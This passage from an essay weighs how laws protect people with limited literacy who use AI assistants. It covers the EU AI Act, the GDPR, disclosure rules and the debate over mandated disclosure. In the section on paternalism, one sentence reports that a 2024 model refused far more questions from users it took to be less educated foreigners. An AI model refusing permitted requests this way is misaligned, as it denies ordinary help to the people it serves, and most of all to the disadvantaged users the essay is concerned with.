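|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerable people | February 2025 | Companies, regulators | Still protects her, if the law counts her as vulnerable |
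| EU AI Act: AI literacy of staff | February 2025, weakened July 2026 | Companies' staff | Helps her indirectly |
| EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 | The user | Protects her only if she hears it |
| EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Trained staff | Still protects her, where it applies |
| EU product liability for software | 9 December 2026 | Producers, courts | Still protects her against injury |
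| GDPR (EU data law): intelligible requests for consent | 2018 | The user, then regulators | Weak, though an unintelligible request doesn't bind her |
| GDPR: no more data than necessary | 2018 | Companies, regulators | Still protects her |
| India: notices in English and 22 other languages | May 2027, under the 2025 rules | The user | Fails unless somebody reads it aloud |
| California: telling patients that AI wrote a message | January 2025 | The patient | Works in phone calls |
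| Texas: telling patients that AI is part of their care | January 2026 | The patient | Fails if the notice is a web link |
| Illinois: ban on AI therapy | August 2025 | Companies, licensed therapists | Still protects her |

The EU AI Act's literacy rule has never covered the public. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, now requires them only to support staff in developing AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too burdensome, especially for small firms. Companies must still consider the people on whom they use AI, so a bank that trains its staff should have customers like Noreen in mind.

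The ban on exploitation covers AI that takes advantage of a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort her behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It doesn't mention limited literacy. A regulator could argue that limited literacy often comes with poverty or disability, but Noreen has no disability and manages her money, so the ban may well not cover her.

The 2026 amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers even a general-purpose image tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. The victim doesn't have to read, notice or approve anything beforehand. Lawmakers could apply the same test to other harms, such as double payments.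 If these were a foreseeable and reproducible result of a product, its maker would have to show adequate measures against them before selling it.

The EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand and stop them, and requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is much more realistic than relying on a user with limited literacy. But "high-risk" mostly means uses such as deciding who gets credit or public benefits, and probably doesn't include a household assistant that pays bills.

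The EU has also postponed these rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two 2025 deadlines for the technical standards and have published only one. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The law firm note Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. A voice assistant can easily meet this duty with one sentence. Noreen would then know she is talking to a machine, which is useful against impostors but doesn't help her judge what it tells her. The law also makes an exception when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, a standard some users will not meet.

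Under the GDPR, a request for consent must be intelligible and in plain language. The EU's data protection authorities interpret "intelligible" as understandable to an average member of the intended audience. If an assistant is sold to everybody, the average customer reads better than Noreen, so a request could meet this standard without her understanding it. But a company that markets a talking assistant to people who struggle to read would have to make its requests clear to them. The rule that companies may collect only the data they need protects her better, because it applies whatever she has agreed to.

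India's rule helps people who read Tamil or Odia but not English. Its 22 translations don't help people who can't read any language unless a person or a program reads one aloud. Dalmia and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of the poorest fifth of Indian women couldn't read at all. California's rule serves people who can't read better. A clinic that uses generative AI for a spoken message about a patient's health must say so aloud at the start and the end, and explain how to reach a human. Texas requires plain language but lets clinics disclose their use of AI through a web link.

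The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and stop companies from excluding their liability by contract. They cover injury and damaged property, so they could apply if an assistant's error led Noreen to take the wrong dose. Courts have yet to settle when a wrong answer counts as a defect. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as paying a bill twice.

### The case against mandated disclosure

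Several of these laws require companies to disclose information to people, an approach the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should largely stop relying on. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them well, and people read, understand and use them, and that each step often fails. Even people who could master one disclosure face far too many to master them all. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

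Their argument about harm matters most for people with limited literacy, because disclosure gives the most help to the people who need it least, and the others may pay for it. Comcast, an American cable company, let customers keep their right to sue if they wrote to the company or used its website within 30 days. Sophisticated customers could do this, and Comcast could pass the cost of their lawsuits on to all its customers. Settings that keep chats out of AI training may work similarly, with careful readers opting out and the company training on everybody else's chats.

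Disclosure can also weaken other protections. American courts may refuse to enforce a contract term that is both oppressive and hidden. If the company can produce a form that the customer signed, the term no longer counts as hidden, so she may lose the case because of a notice she couldn't read. Lawmakers who have required a notice may also feel they have dealt with the problem.

In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of this but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and would test each disclosure requirement separately. When the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell significantly. Makers of low-fat dressings had already been labelling theirs, so the law mainly revealed the fat content of the others. After Los Angeles required restaurants to display hygiene grades, illness from food fell by 20%. Similar grades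 in San Diego and New York brought no health benefit, apparently because inspectors in San Diego gave nearly everyone an A and New York's scores were inconsistent. Bubb wants to know why the Los Angeles grades worked.

Bubb points out that some disclosures change behavior without informing anybody. Starbucks customers bought 6% fewer calories per transaction after calorie counts appeared, although surveys found no significant improvement in what they knew about calories. Bubb regards such disclosures as a form of pressure that needs the same justification as a rule. Where experts know what is best for nearly everyone, he thinks a direct mandate or ban will often work better than a label. This reasoning seems to apply to double payments, which nobody wants.

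Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem right about documents addressed to Noreen herself, but their argument is weaker against information that other people use. They agree that restaurant grades lead some restaurants to clean up, which benefits even customers who never read the grades. Researchers could compare the terms of six AI assistants only because the companies had published them. A journalist needs the old version of a policy to show what changed, a regulator needs something to hold the company to, and an adviser who helps Noreen claim a refund needs the written terms. Publishing these documents takes none of her time or attention.

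The law could keep the duty to publish but stop companies from using publication as proof that a particular customer knew or accepted something. That would remove much of the harm Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe while keeping the benefit to journalists and advisers. Publication would still burden small companies more than large ones, because the cost of preparing a document doesn't depend on the number of customers.

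Another proposal is to require sellers to offer a basic, uniform option alongside their other products. For AI assistants, this could be a standard account with the same spending limit and refund rule at every company. A charity could then explain it to everybody in one recording.

### Is this paternalism?

A critic could object that adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, and that limits chosen by experts treat people who read poorly like children. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that bans have drawbacks. Risky mortgages, for example, let some people buy and keep homes they could not otherwise have had.

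But most of these safeguards don't override anybody's decision. Software that stops Noreen from paying the gas company twice helps her do what she meant to do. Testing, refunds and liability don't limit her choices and may add to them, since she can try a new feature without risking the rent. A default restricts her only slightly if she can change it. American patients can likewise ask for their prescriptions in ordinary packaging instead of with the child-resistant cap. Some children are poisoned as a result, whereas the losses from a higher spending limit would fall mostly on Noreen, so she has a stronger case for an exception.

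The exception has to be as easy for her to use as it is for Helen, the retired solicitor. If users have to work through a page of written settings to raise the limit, it will bind only poor readers. For the same reason, the limits should apply to all users at first. A company that guessed from a customer's speech that she reads badly, and quietly gave her a weaker product, would insult her and often be wrong. Trying to protect users can also lead a model to refuse them, as when a 2024 model declined far more questions from users it took to be less educated foreigners.

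The objection is strongest against bans such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy. People who can't afford a therapist, or can't fill in the forms to get one, often have no other help if the product is banned. A ban therefore needs evidence that the product leaves them worse off than they would be without it.

### What a test of understanding would cost

A company could protect people by admitting only those who understand. In two of the consent studies, more than half of the participants missed at least one question on the first attempt, so a company that asked only once would turn away most people like them. Nearly all of them eventually passed, but staff had explained the material to them, and an app would have to explain it nearly as well.

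Requiring users to understand an AI system before they can use it would often exclude the people with the most to gain. Dalmia and colleagues report that almost every social benefit in India starts with a form, and that health workers, who are already short of time, enrol people one conversation at a time. A mother who can't read has to wait for a health worker. FormBharo lets her enrol by talking, with nothing to type or install.

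The evidence that such systems help is encouraging but thin. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, is piloting FormBharo, and the published results so far measure the software's accuracy, not whether more mothers enrol or get better care. Dalmia and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in which people completed significantly more tasks with a well-designed speech system than by pressing phone keys, whether or not they could read well. A simpler Indian service that plays recorded health messages over the phone has reached more than 10 million subscribers.

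*Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one adult with Down syndrome who used a commercial voice assistant at home for nine months. The assistant supported entertainment, finding information, daily routines and independence, but it had trouble with unusual speech, depended on particular wording and lost track of the conversation between turns. Many of the failures seemed to come from the assistant's limits rather than the user's abilities. One person can't show how common this is, and Down syndrome differs from limited literacy, but an entry test would have attributed the system's failures to the user.

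The study of women in rural India compared voice interviews, by web and by phone, with paper forms that a volunteer read aloud. The researchers obtained consent by speaking to each woman in her preferred language, so they could include those who couldn't read a form. However, the study was open to any married woman without an undergraduate degree, and many such women read well. The volunteers also make it hard to know how the women would have managed alone.

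A system can exclude the people it is meant to help even if it doesn't test their understanding. FormBharo ends the call if it can't get a valid answer to a required question, such as the caller's district, after a few attempts. A mother whose accent the software doesn't recognise may fail to enrol even though she answered correctly every time. Passing such calls to a health worker would prevent this.

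Whether to require understanding also depends on how Noreen would manage without the assistant. Suppose that ten letters a year require her to do something. On her own she handles four correctly, leaving some of the others unopened and misunderstanding the rest. The assistant gets nine right and misreads one. Barring her from using it would prevent that misreading but leave her with six failures instead of one. Exclusion might still be worth it if the misread letter was an instruction to stop taking a dangerous medicine, but a phone call from a pharmacist would prevent that mistake without taking away the assistant's help with the other letters.

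Even if a company promises refunds, it still needs a user's permission to take her money. Nearly every theory of consent requires her to know that she can refuse and roughly what the assistant will do, and the company can explain both aloud in a minute. If it has capped her losses and will refund its own mistakes, it has less reason to require her to understand error rates and liability clauses as well. When a company says that only users who understand the risks may use its product, it is worth first asking which of those risks it could remove.
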